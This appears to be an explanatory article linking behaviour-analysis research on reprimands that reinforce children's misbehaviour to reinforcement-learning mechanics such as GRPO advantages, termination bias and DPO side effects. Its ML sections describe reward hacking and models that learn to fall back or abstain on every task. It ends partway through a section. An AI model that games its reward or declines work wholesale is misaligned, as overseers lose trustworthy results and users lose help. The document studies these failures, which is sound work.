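# When corrective feedback becomes a reward signal during model training

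## What does it mean for a correction to act as a reward?

Corrective feedback is any response from a teacher, trainer or grading program that is meant to reduce or improve a learner's behaviour. Sometimes the behaviour it follows becomes more frequent instead. Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who study how consequences change what people and animals do, have described this in classrooms and clinics. Machine-learning researchers have found similar results in systems that learn from scores, human interventions and written comments.

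Baker, Moola and Willoughby (1978), in *The Elimination of a Child's Disruptive Behaviour in the Classroom*, followed an eight-year-old boy in a Dublin class of 47. His teacher scolded him for shouting out of turn and gave him no approval when he was working. The researchers asked her to ignore the disruption and praise the work. On the first day she found this too hard and shouted "sit down" whenever he stood up, and his shouting and off-task behaviour increased. From the second day she managed it. His aggressive acts fell from 10.5 an hour before the change to 1.0 during it, and to none three months later, while his on-task behaviour nearly tripled. Shouting fell from 19.8 an hour to 13.8, then rose to 21.0 at the follow-up, when the teacher was scolding it more often than she had at the start.

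Baker and colleagues concluded that the scolding had kept the disruption going, because the boy got very little other attention. That is plausible, but the data are thin. They studied one child, with one observer whose counts nobody checked, and the praise began just as the scolding stopped, so the praise alone might have reduced the disruption. The aggression figures are also hard to explain this way, because the teacher had scolded only about one aggressive act in twenty before the change, which left little scolding to withdraw.

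The teacher here is the overseer, the person or program that judges a learner's behaviour and responds to it. Her scolding is a correction, which is any response intended to make a behaviour rarer or better. A correction may not have its intended effect, and psychologists have terms for the effect it does have.

### Reinforcers and punishers

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and a punisher is a consequence that makes it less frequent. Neither definition depends on what anyone intended. A Macmillan psychology textbook says that a spanking must count as reinforcement if the child goes on disobeying, but the child might have disobeyed just as often without it, in which case the spanking neither reinforced nor punished the disobedience. Catania and Barto's encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement* is stricter, requiring that the behaviour become more frequent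 because of consequences it produced. If pressing a lever brings a shock and the rat starts to jump more, the shock has reinforced neither the pressing nor the jumping. To establish the causal link, behaviour analysts run a functional analysis, an experiment that varies the consequences of a behaviour to find which one maintains it.

Positive reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent by adding something, as when a rat presses a lever more often because pressing it delivers food. Negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent by removing something unpleasant, such as a loud noise, so it is not punishment, though people often use the term that way. A correction can reinforce behaviour in either way. Iwata (2016), in *Functional Analysis of Problem Behavior*, gives attention as the social kind of positive reinforcement and removal of a task as the social kind of negative reinforcement.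 If a pupil throws a book, a lecture may give them attention, and being sent to stand in the corridor may get them out of arithmetic.

A learner can be reinforced without knowing it. In an experiment described in the Macmillan textbook, Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959) played harsh noise to volunteers and stopped it whenever a very small muscle in the left thumb contracted. The contractions increased dramatically, although the volunteers could not feel them and none guessed that they controlled the noise. Calling scolding a reinforcer therefore doesn't imply that the child is trying to get scolded.

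### Reward as a number

In machine learning, a reward is the number that designers set a training algorithm to increase. Engineers call it a reward even when it is negative. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby (2022) regards the choice of reward function as arguably the most important control a designer has.

Psychologists call something a "reinforcer" only after seeing its effect on behaviour, whereas a machine-learning designer sets the reward beforehand. A reward of −1 is meant to punish a behaviour, but whether the behaviour becomes rarer depends on the rest of the calculation. The designer and the learner are also usually separate parties. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) formalises this arrangement, in which one party has the preferences and the other receives a learning signal meant to reflect them. An overseer's disapproval changes what a policy learns only if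 a person or program puts it into that signal or into the training data.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates state, action and reward with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. At each step $t$, the thermostat is in a state $s_t$ (the temperature), takes an action $a_t$ (heater on or off) and receives a reward $r_t$, which is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

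The **policy** is the learner's rule for choosing actions, written as the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A thermostat that always turns the heater on below 70°F has a policy that gives "on" a probability of 1 at those temperatures. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs.

A **trajectory** is one complete attempt at a task, with all its steps and the responses to them:

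$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$$

The **return** is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. A thermostat trained on return can learn to heat a cold room, even though switching the heater on brings no reward until the room is warm. For the same reason, training can credit a mistake with rewards that come after someone has corrected it.

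A **baseline** is a standard of comparison for the return. A common choice is the average return that the policy earns from that state:

$$b(s) = v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The **advantage** is how much better an action does than that average, where $q^\pi(s,a)$ stands for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$$

Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most of the cases that matter here, nudge the policy's parameters so that actions with positive advantage become more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write out the effect of one small step of size $\eta$ on the action taken:

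$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \approx \eta\, A\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \rVert^2$$

The step size is positive and a squared length cannot be negative, so the sign of $A$ alone sets the direction. (This holds for one action considered in isolation. A real update adds up the pushes from many actions that share the same parameters, and they can interfere.)

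It may look odd to subtract a baseline at all, since doing so can turn a positive number into a negative one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the standard justification. The probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to 1, whatever the parameters, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

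On average, the baseline doesn't change the direction of learning, and a well-chosen one makes the estimate of that direction less noisy. But it can determine whether the update from a single attempt makes a behaviour more or less likely. A score of −1 makes the behaviour less likely only if the baseline is higher than −1.

Two training methods will recur. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model to them (a second network that gives any answer a score), and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers. The method usually treats a whole answer as a single action, with no discounting. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a way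 of doing the reinforcement-learning part without a separate network to estimate the baseline. It samples $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's own average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The usual version also divides this by the group's standard deviation. When the reward is a single score for the whole answer, every token (word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad step in a well-scored answer along with the rest. *CoRPO* (2025) objects that the method compares each answer only with the other samples, not with any absolute standard of correctness. A wrong answer can therefore get a positive advantage when the other samples scored worse.

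### Three claims

Someone who reports that "the correction acted as a reward" could mean any of these:

- (a) The update makes the corrected behaviour more likely.
- (b) The agent comes to bring corrections about because they lead to higher return.
- (c) The measure that the system optimises counts a correction as success.

Claim (a) is about arithmetic, and anyone with access to the model can check it by comparing the probability of the behaviour before and after the update. Ono and colleagues make a similar assumption about reward hacking, in which a policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. They assume this often happens because the advantage has the wrong sign. The reward model scores a bad answer too highly, and the update makes that answer more common. Their method gives less weight to answers whose advantage would change sign under a small change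 to the reward model, and it beat the alternatives in most of their tests. This result fits the assumption but doesn't quite establish it, since giving less weight to doubtful answers might help for other reasons. They were also studying errors in the reward model rather than the effects of scolding or blocking an agent, but the same mechanism applies to both. If the advantage is still positive after a correction, for whatever reason, the mistake becomes more likely, even if the agent has no preference for being corrected.

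Claim (b) is much stronger, because it requires the correction to be part of the reason for the mistake. In symbols, the agent has to be in a situation where

$$q^\pi(s, \text{mistake}) > q^\pi(s, \text{correct action})$$

and where the difference comes from what the correction brings. The correction itself may score zero or worse. Many algorithms estimate the advantage one step at a time, as

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v^\pi(s_{t+1}) - v^\pi(s_t)$$

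so an action with no immediate reward still gets a positive push if it leads to a state from which things tend to go well. If a correction reliably brings expert help and a finished task, the state just after it has a high value, and a mistake that leads there can gain from that. Psychologists know something similar as a secondary reinforcer, a stimulus that becomes reinforcing through learning, like the plastic tokens that patients in some institutions could exchange for treats. The natural test is to keep the correction, remove whatever pays off after it, and continue training. If the payoff was maintaining the mistakes, they should become rarer.

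Claim (c) is about what a measure records. A website that counts replies as engagement records a furious reply and an admiring one as the same event. The claim can be true even if nothing learns from the measure, in which case no behaviour changes. Even if a model does learn from it, mistakes need not increase. Suppose a corrected answer earns one point and an answer that was right the first time earns two. The measure then counts the correction as a success, but the model still earns more by getting the answer right the first time.

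Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. A rise in errors during training is compatible with (b), but also with a badly assigned score or unstable training. An observer of the Dublin boy could only count behaviours and responses. Developers training a model can log the rewards, the sign of each advantage and the resulting probabilities, and can rerun the training with one consequence altered, so they have less excuse for conflating the claims.

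### The forms a correction takes in training

A reprimand only expresses disapproval. In training, it typically becomes a score, such as a penalty of −1 or a thumbs-down. Its effect on the model then depends on what the algorithm compares the score with and which steps it assigns the score to.

A **refusal** blocks or replaces what the learner tried to do, as when a program rejects a command or a safety driver takes the wheel. It changes what happens next, and the new situation may be better than the one the learner would have reached unaided, so a refusal can alter the return even with no score attached.

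A **critique** is feedback in words about what was wrong and perhaps how to fix it. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, distinguishes critiques from numerical scores and from signals that are only implicit in preference data. Wu notes that critiques carry more information than scores but may need additional processing before some algorithms can use them. A developer can have another model turn the critique into a number, show the critique to the model being trained before its second attempt, or add the whole exchange, including the mistake, to the training data that the model learns to imitate.

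The categories overlap in practice. When a user types "no, that's wrong, it should be Tuesday", one system might log it as a bad rating, another as an additional message in the conversation, and a third as a pair of answers with the second preferred.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A child may value attention for its own sake, or nearly so, before any particular teacher starts scolding. Iwata treats a lack of attention as a condition that makes attention a stronger reinforcer, much as hunger makes food a stronger one. This is why a reprimand can strengthen the behaviour it follows, even when nobody in the classroom has set it up as a reward.

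A model has no such liking unless training rewards behavior that draws corrections. If a developer leaves a reprimand out of the reward, the later course of the trajectory and the training text, it cannot strengthen any behavior, however often the overseer repeats it. A user who scolds a finished chatbot may change its next reply, but the scolding does not change the model's parameters unless somebody later trains on the conversation. Deprivation has no direct counterpart either. A reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first occasion and on the thousandth, although the advantage shrinks as the baseline rises toward the reward the policy now receives. An account of a model that errs because of its corrections therefore has to identify whether they reinforce the errors through the score, through what happens after the correction, or through the text the model learns from.

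## When do reprimands strengthen behaviour in people?

Behaviour analysts run a functional analysis to find out whether reprimands are maintaining a behaviour. Lovaas and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 1965 with a nine-year-old girl who injured herself. She injured herself more when adults responded with sympathetic comments and less when the comments stopped. Other researchers found people who injured themselves to get out of tasks, and in 1977 Carr argued that the cause probably differs from person to person, so clinicians should test for several causes. Iwata and colleagues published a method for doing this in 1982 (reprinted in 1994). *Functional analysis* (2023), a review of the method's history, describes their procedure step by step.

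The study included nine children and adolescents with developmental disabilities who banged their heads, slapped their faces or bit themselves. Each took part in four kinds of 15-minute sessions, which alternated over several days.

| Condition | Situation | What follows self-injury | Reinforcer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Toys are available, but the adult is busy with other work | The adult immediately comments on the behaviour and briefly touches the child | Attention |
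| Demand | The adult sets difficult schoolwork and praises the child for doing it | The adult stops the task and turns away for 30 seconds | Escape from work |
| Alone | An empty room with no toys and no adult | Nothing | The sensation the behaviour itself produces |
| Play (the control) | Toys, no work, and friendly attention every 30 seconds if the child is not self-injuring | Nothing, because the adult ignores it | None |

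The analyst calculates the rate of self-injury in each session and plots the four conditions as separate lines on one graph. If a child hits herself four times a minute in the attention sessions and about once every five minutes in the others, attention is probably maintaining the hitting. If the demand line is high as well, escape probably contributes. If all four lines are high, either the behaviour produces its own reinforcer or the test has failed to identify the cause.

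For most of the nine children, self-injury was consistently highest in one condition, but which one varied from child to child. Neither the form nor the severity of the self-injury predicted the condition. Two children who bang their heads equally hard may therefore need opposite treatments, because ignoring the behaviour withholds the attention that reinforces it in one child but may give the other a break from work.

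A weakness of this comparison is that the attention and play sessions differ both in what follows self-injury and in how much attention the child gets beforehand. Hanley (2012) proposed two conditions that are identical except that the suspected reinforcer follows the behaviour in only one. His version is quicker and better controlled, but it usually combines several suspected reinforcers, so a positive result may not show which of them matters.

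Fisher, Piazza and Chiang (1996) found that the length of the reinforcer alone could change rates of problem behaviour. A comment lasts a few seconds, for example, while a break from work lasts thirty. Reviewers disagree about whether longer reinforcers lead to more problem behaviour or less. *Functional analysis* reports that it was most common where the reinforcer lasted longest, while Harper (2014), in *Preference and Reinforcer Effects of Different Forms of Attention in Young Children*, reports that longer access led to less of it.

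### How often attention is the cause

Hanley and colleagues (2003) collected 277 studies and examined 536 graphs of results. Attention maintained the behaviour in 25% of the graphs, escape in about 35%, sensations from the behaviour itself in 16%, and access to an object such as a toy in 10%. More than one consequence maintained it in about 14%.

Melanson and Fahmie (2023) repeated the review for the following decade, covering 1,333 outcomes from 326 studies. A single consequence explained the behaviour in 61% of cases. The most common was escape, followed by the sensations the behaviour itself produces, then attention. Attention also appeared in several of the common combinations of consequences. It is one of the main causes of serious problem behaviour, but not in most cases.

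These percentages also don't apply to an ordinary classroom. Over 90% of the participants in the studies that Hanley and colleagues reviewed had developmental disabilities, and many had behaviour serious enough to need specialist treatment. There are fewer experiments with other children. Harper recounts that McKerchar and Thompson (2004) watched 14 typically developing preschoolers and found that attention was the most common consequence of their aggression, disruption and self-injury. But adults react to most loud or dangerous behaviour, whether or not their reaction reinforces it. Beavers and colleagues (2013) noted that this kind of observation poorly predicts the results of a functional analysis, although it can help rule out an unlikely cause.

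### Is it the disapproval or just the attention?

The attention condition combines a disapproving comment with a touch, so a high rate of the behaviour in that condition doesn't show that the child is responding to the disapproval. Several experiments have looked at reprimands more directly.

Madsen and colleagues (1968) asked the teachers of a first-grade class to tell children more often to sit down, and more children stood up. When the teachers instead praised children for sitting and working, fewer stood up. This is probably the best-known classroom demonstration of reprimands strengthening behaviour, and it involved a whole class rather than one troubled child. The study didn't separate the effect of the command's words from the effect of the attention that came with them.

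Another 1996 experiment by Fisher and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reprimand's content from the effect of being spoken to. They worked with a boy whose destructive behaviour was maintained by attention, and compared reprimands about what he had just done with unrelated remarks, such as a comment on the weather. He was more destructive when the behaviour produced reprimands, so for him, at least, being spoken to did not explain the whole effect.

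Piazza and colleagues (1999) found that reprimands reinforced problem behaviour in two people with developmental disabilities, but also reinforced appropriate behaviour when the researchers delivered them for that instead. When both praise and reprimands were available, praise no longer reinforced appropriate behaviour. The researchers thought reprimands had become the more powerful reinforcer because these two people had been reprimanded for misbehaving far more often than they had been praised for behaving well. That fits the data, though the experiment did not create or vary those histories.

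Kodak, Northup and Kelley (2007) compared six responses to the problem behaviour of two children: reprimands, unrelated comments, tickles, eye contact, praise and putting the child's hands down. One child misbehaved more when this brought reprimands or tickles, and the other misbehaved most when it brought reprimands or unrelated comments. Reprimands ranked near the top for both children, but the rest of the ranking differed, so "attention" is too broad a term for what maintained the behaviour.

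Fisher, Piazza and Kodak had five participants between them in these comparisons, and a functional analysis had already shown that attention maintained the behaviour of Kodak's two. The small numbers matter less for establishing cause than they would in a medical trial, because each person serves as their own control. According to Hartmann and Hall's *The Changing Criterion Design*, applied researchers had mainly used two designs, reversal and multiple-baseline. In a reversal design, the researcher introduces a consequence, removes it and introduces it again. If the behaviour changes each time, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. In a multiple-baseline design, the researcher starts treatment at different times for different behaviours, people or settings, and each should change only when its own treatment starts. Hartmann and Hall add a variant in which the researcher moves the target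 in steps and checks whether the behaviour follows.

These designs can show convincingly that reprimands reinforced one boy's hitting, but not how many other children would respond the same way. Adding up published cases doesn't solve this if researchers choose unusual cases or editors prefer clear results. A reversal can also fail even if reprimands did reinforce the behaviour, because a child who has learned a better way to get attention may keep using it after the treatment stops.

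### When reprimands do reduce behaviour

Van Houten and colleagues (1982) found that reprimands could reduce disruption in classrooms, and that how teachers delivered them made a large difference. A reprimand worked better when the teacher made eye contact and held the pupil firmly by the shoulder, and better from one metre away than from seven. Reprimanding one pupil also reduced disruption by a pupil sitting nearby.

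These results are hard to reconcile with any general claim that scolding rewards children. Eye contact, touch and closeness all give a pupil more attention, so they should have increased the disruption if attention had been maintaining it. The neighbour also behaved better without being reprimanded, perhaps because children take a reprimand to someone nearby as a warning. For these pupils, the unpleasantness of a close, firm reprimand evidently outweighed whatever they gained from the attention.

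What decides between the two outcomes? Much seems to depend on what else the child can get attention for. Harper describes the **matching law**, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated in the 1960s. It states that people and animals divide their behaviour between two options in proportion to the reinforcers each one brings:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the rates of two behaviours, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of reinforcement for them. Suppose a pupil gets 12 reprimands an hour for disruption and 4 friendly comments an hour for working, and that both kinds of attention are equally reinforcing to him. Under the law, disruption should make up 12/16, or 75%, of the two behaviours combined. If the teacher raises the comments on his work to 12 an hour, the predicted share falls to 50%, even though she reprimands him as often as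 before. Martens and colleagues (1990) found that pupils' on-task behaviour did match the attention their teacher gave it. The assumption of equal value is doubtful, however, since Piazza's participants did not value praise and reprimands equally.

In most of the experiments Harper reviews, people also worked harder for attention after a period without it and less hard after plenty of it. Delay weakens attention as a reinforcer too. Infants vocalised most when an adult responded at once, and less when the response came 3, 6 or 10 seconds later. People usually reprimand an offence within a second or two, but ten minutes of quiet work offers no obvious moment for praise.

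Broussard and Northup (1997) found that disruptive classroom behaviour was more sensitive to attention from classmates than to attention from adults. A reprimand shouted across the room could therefore strengthen disruption by making classmates turn and look, even if the pupil dislikes being told off.

Some people find attention unpleasant. *Assessment and treatment of social avoidance* describes people whose problem behaviour was linked to avoiding social interaction. An adult who responded by talking to them more would give them what they wanted to avoid, while one who walked away would reinforce the behaviour. The researchers tried several ways of making social interaction less unpleasant for three of them. The only one that reliably reduced problem behaviour and increased social interaction was reinforcing an alternative behaviour while no longer reinforcing the problem behaviour.

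### When the correction is a way out

In 1976, Carr and colleagues studied a boy who injured himself often when adults gave him instructions and much less when they didn't. They then ended the instructions with different phrases. When an adult said "Okay, let's go", which normally meant that the work was over, he stopped hurting himself. When the adult said "The sky is blue", he kept hurting himself. Both phrases gave him the same amount of attention, but only the first signalled that the demands had ended.

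Behaviour like this is **escape-maintained**, meaning it continues because it removes something the person wants to avoid. If a pupil misbehaves to get out of a lesson, sending them out of the room as punishment reinforces the misbehaviour. The same measure can work well for a pupil who misbehaves for attention, because it removes the audience, and Harper lists time-out among the treatments for attention-maintained behaviour. A teacher can't tell which effect the punishment will have from the punishment alone.

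One remedy is to keep the task going whatever the pupil does, but this can require physically guiding someone who is struggling. Slocum and Vollmer (2015) describe the search for treatments that need no physical contact. Complying with an instruction competes with misbehaving to escape it, so rewarding compliance should reduce the misbehaviour. Earlier studies found that this worked, and some found that giving reinforcers on a schedule, whatever the person did, worked too. *An evaluation of the interaction between quality of attention and negative reinforcement* (2009) tested a related idea with two typically developing children who misbehaved to avoid work. The children could choose between schoolwork and free play throughout. The researchers could shift both children's choices toward schoolwork by pairing it with high-quality attention.

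### Why adults keep reprimanding

Adults may keep using reprimands, even if they sometimes make behaviour worse, because the misbehaviour pauses immediately afterwards. Miller, Lerman and Fritz (2010) tested this explanation in *An Experimental Analysis of Negative Reinforcement Contingencies for Adult‐Delivered Reprimands*. Seven adults each taught a simulated lesson to an experimenter who played a student with developmental disabilities and misbehaved during it. In some sessions the "student" stopped misbehaving when the adult reprimanded them, while in others the reprimand made no difference. The results suggested that the immediate pause reinforced the adults for reprimanding.

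This is negative reinforcement, because the reprimand removes something unpleasant for the adult. Combined with the experiments on children, it suggests a loop. The child disrupts the lesson, the adult scolds, and the child stops for a moment, perhaps because he now has the attention he wanted. The pause makes the adult more likely to scold next time, and the scolding makes the child more likely to disrupt. Wesley Becker, who worked with Madsen on the "sit down" experiment, called this the criticism trap. The adult sees each reprimand work within seconds but can't easily notice that disruptions are becoming more frequent over the month.

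Miller and colleagues demonstrated only the adult's half of the loop, because their student was following a script and could not learn from the reprimands. They described the findings as preliminary. Still, the result helps explain why the teacher in Dublin found it so hard to stop shouting "sit down". A teacher who ignores a disruption gives up the few seconds of quiet that a reprimand would bring.

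### Withholding attention, teaching a request and giving attention freely

The most direct treatment for attention-maintained behaviour is **extinction**, which means no longer delivering the reinforcer. Lovaas and Simmons (1969) left two children with developmental disabilities alone, so that their self-injury brought no comment or contact, and it eventually stopped. For behaviour maintained by escape, extinction means that the task continues. Walking away could end the task and reinforce the behaviour, which is one reason "just ignore it" is poor general advice.

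When a behaviour's reinforcer stops, the behaviour often becomes more frequent or forceful for a while before it declines. This temporary rise is called an **extinction burst**. Lerman, Iwata and Wallace (1999) examined 41 cases of treatment for self-injury and found a burst, an increase in aggression or both in nearly half. Both were less common when clinicians combined extinction with another treatment. A burst is dangerous if the behaviour is head-banging, and it also tempts adults to give in. Giving in at the peak of a burst reinforces the behaviour in its most extreme form. Giving in only occasionally is also a problem, because behaviour that has been reinforced intermittently tends to last longer once reinforcement stops. In one experiment Harper describes, infants whose smiles had received attention only some of the time smiled more during extinction than infants whose smiles had received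 it every time.

**Functional communication training** leaves the reinforcer available but changes how the person gets it. The clinician identifies what maintains the problem behaviour and teaches the person an acceptable way to request it, such as handing over a card to ask for company or a break. The request should take little effort, because the problem behaviour already gets the person the same thing. Clinicians often use extinction for the problem behaviour at the same time.

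Coffee and colleagues (2020) reviewed 17 studies that used Hanley's paired test to plan treatment, which was nearly always functional communication training. Problem behaviour fell by about 90% across the studies, and half reported that it stopped completely. However, researchers connected with Hanley's laboratory conducted 11 of the 17 studies, and only a fifth checked whether the improvement lasted. Most of the evidence also comes from clinics. Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, counted 250 uses of the training in 63 articles published between 2014 and 2024. About three-quarters took place in outpatient clinics and under 4% in schools, and about three-quarters of the participants were autistic.

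In **noncontingent reinforcement**, the adult gives attention on a schedule, say every 30 seconds, regardless of what the person is doing. Misbehaving then no longer makes attention more likely:

$$P(\text{attention} \mid \text{misbehaviour}) = P(\text{attention} \mid \text{no misbehaviour})$$

The person also has less reason to seek attention, because they already get plenty. A meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues (2015) reported an average effect of $d = -1.58$, meaning that problem behaviour fell by 1.58 standard deviations. If a child averaged 20 incidents a session with a standard deviation of 5, this effect would bring the average down to about 12. The figure isn't comparable with effect sizes from group trials, where it would be enormous, because single-case researchers measure the spread between one person's sessions, which can be much narrower than the spread between people.

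Scheduled attention will sometimes arrive just after the person misbehaves, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, conclude that accidental reinforcement of the misbehaviour is rare and short-lived. When researchers trained pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivered the food on a timer, pecking often fell almost to zero. In 1948, B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at fixed times and reported that each bird developed its own odd ritual, which he attributed to accidental reinforcement. Later observers found that the rituals were much alike from bird to bird and resembled ordinary foraging. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think that scheduled reinforcers may reduce problem behaviour partly by prompting other behaviour that competes with it, and not only by breaking the link between misbehaviour and attention.

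Few parents or teachers can attend to one child every 30 seconds all day, so clinicians start with frequent attention and gradually lengthen the intervals, checking that the problem behaviour stays low.

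## How can a penalty make the penalised behaviour more likely?

If a penalty strengthens a model's behaviour, the reason must be how the update uses the score, because, unlike a child, a model doesn't enjoy attention.

### A penalty that beats the average

Since the update follows the sign of the advantage, a negative score can still push an answer up. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers to one prompt, and a grader scores them −1, −1, −3 and −3. Under GRPO, the group's mean is −2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are

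$$A_{(-1)} = \frac{-1-(-2)}{1} = +1, \qquad A_{(-3)} = \frac{-3-(-2)}{1} = -1$$

The update makes the two answers scored −1 more likely, although the grader meant both scores as penalties. If all four answers score −1, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Reinforcing milder mistakes may be progress if the model later produces better answers. It does harm when the model rarely produces anything better, because the milder mistakes keep scoring higher than the answers they are compared with, and training keeps reinforcing them.

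The sign can't flip like this if the grader only marks answers right or wrong. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) derives the advantages for that case. When a fraction $p$ of the group is right, a right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With one right answer in four, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58.

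With right-or-wrong marking, though, a group with no right answers contributes nothing to training. According to *I-SDPO* (2026), a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all 16 of its attempts in 18.5% of groups. *ANCORA* (2026) describes a harder case, where only one output in 256 is valid and about 97% of eight-sample groups give no gradient. It reports that training got worse when outputs with valid syntax but the wrong meaning received partial credit, which developers may add so that the model can learn from its failures.

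Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied a case where a length penalty did the grading. They trained a small reasoning model on mathematics, with a bonus for short right answers and, in some runs, a penalty on wrong answers that depended on length. Take two wrong answers of lengths $\ell_1 < \ell_2$, each with reward $-\beta\ell$. The shorter one's advantage is

$$A_1 = \frac{-\beta\ell_1 + \beta(\ell_1+\ell_2)/2}{\beta(\ell_2-\ell_1)/2} = +1$$

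The penalty weight $\beta$ cancels, so in this group a tiny penalty reinforces the shorter wrong answer as strongly as a large one. With $\beta = 0.01$, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 steps, and average output length from 5,553 tokens to 901.

The arithmetic is right, but the experiment is weak evidence that this effect caused the collapse. One of the two runs with no penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, to 59.6%. The paper's formula for the penalised runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of the assumption in its analysis. If Lee and colleagues actually used that formula, their explanation can't be correct.

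### When being stopped is the cheaper option

A penalty can also reinforce a behaviour by sparing the learner something worse. Suppose a robot pays 1 for every step it takes and has ten steps left, and that an overseer who stops it charges 5. With no discounting, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{continue}} = -10, \qquad G_{\text{stopped}} = -5$$

If the robot is currently stopped half the time, the baseline is −7.5 and the advantage of being stopped is +2.5, so training will make stops more common. This resembles the pupil who misbehaves to get out of arithmetic, and it meets the stronger definition of a correction acting as a reward because the stop itself gives the mistake its advantage.

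The designer can fix this example by setting the penalty for a stop above 10 or the reward for finishing above 5. The robot's best choice also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the penalties for the ten steps add up to about 6.5, so being stopped is still better for the robot, but at $\gamma = 0.8$ they add up to about 4.5 and the robot does better to carry on.

This problem arose in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined methods that train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent gets a higher reward for actions that pass as the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is $\log D$, which is never positive. Many implementations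 also give the state after an episode ends a reward of zero, often without anyone choosing that value. An agent that is penalised at every step then gets the highest total reward by ending the episode quickly, even if it imitates the expert poorly.

Another common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it encourages agents to move in loops and put off finishing. A third version can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies an untrained learner, so most of the learner's rewards are negative and agents commonly end episodes early.

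This kind of bias can be mistaken for skill. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot without any expert recordings, fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 so that every action earned the same positive reward. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because both the task and the constant reward favoured staying upright.

Their remedy was to learn a reward for the end state as well. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to quit early "termination bias" and argues that this remedy may not be enough when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. *DERAIL* (2020) turned the problem into two tests. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states or leave, but every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased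 towards leaving does well when steps earn −1 and badly when they earn +1.

Language models face a similar choice when developers let them decline a task. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can succeed, fall back on a safe option or make an error, where training maximises

$$J = p_{\text{success}} + c\,p_{\text{fallback}}$$

In the worst case, the model learns to fall back every time. This is hard to reverse because the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes.

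Abstaining is often the right choice. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. It becomes a problem when the model makes the same choice on every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) includes a proof that this collapse doesn't happen if the answer-or-abstain policy has a separate setting for each situation. Language models, however, use the same parameters for every prompt, so a penalty for one output can change the probability of others.

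### Pushing one answer down moves its neighbours

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$, and the product of the two gives the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability:

$$z_v = \langle W_v, h \rangle$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), by widening the gap between their log-probabilities. If each answer is a single token, the gap is $\langle W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}, h\rangle$. Training therefore moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which shifts every token's logit:

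$$\Delta z_v \propto \langle W_v,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

Imagine that each vector is a single number for how affirmative the word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The direction of the update is −1 − (−2) = +1, so the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, "No" falls by 1 and "Never" falls by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the developer wanted, but the winner is "Yes". (Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them too.)

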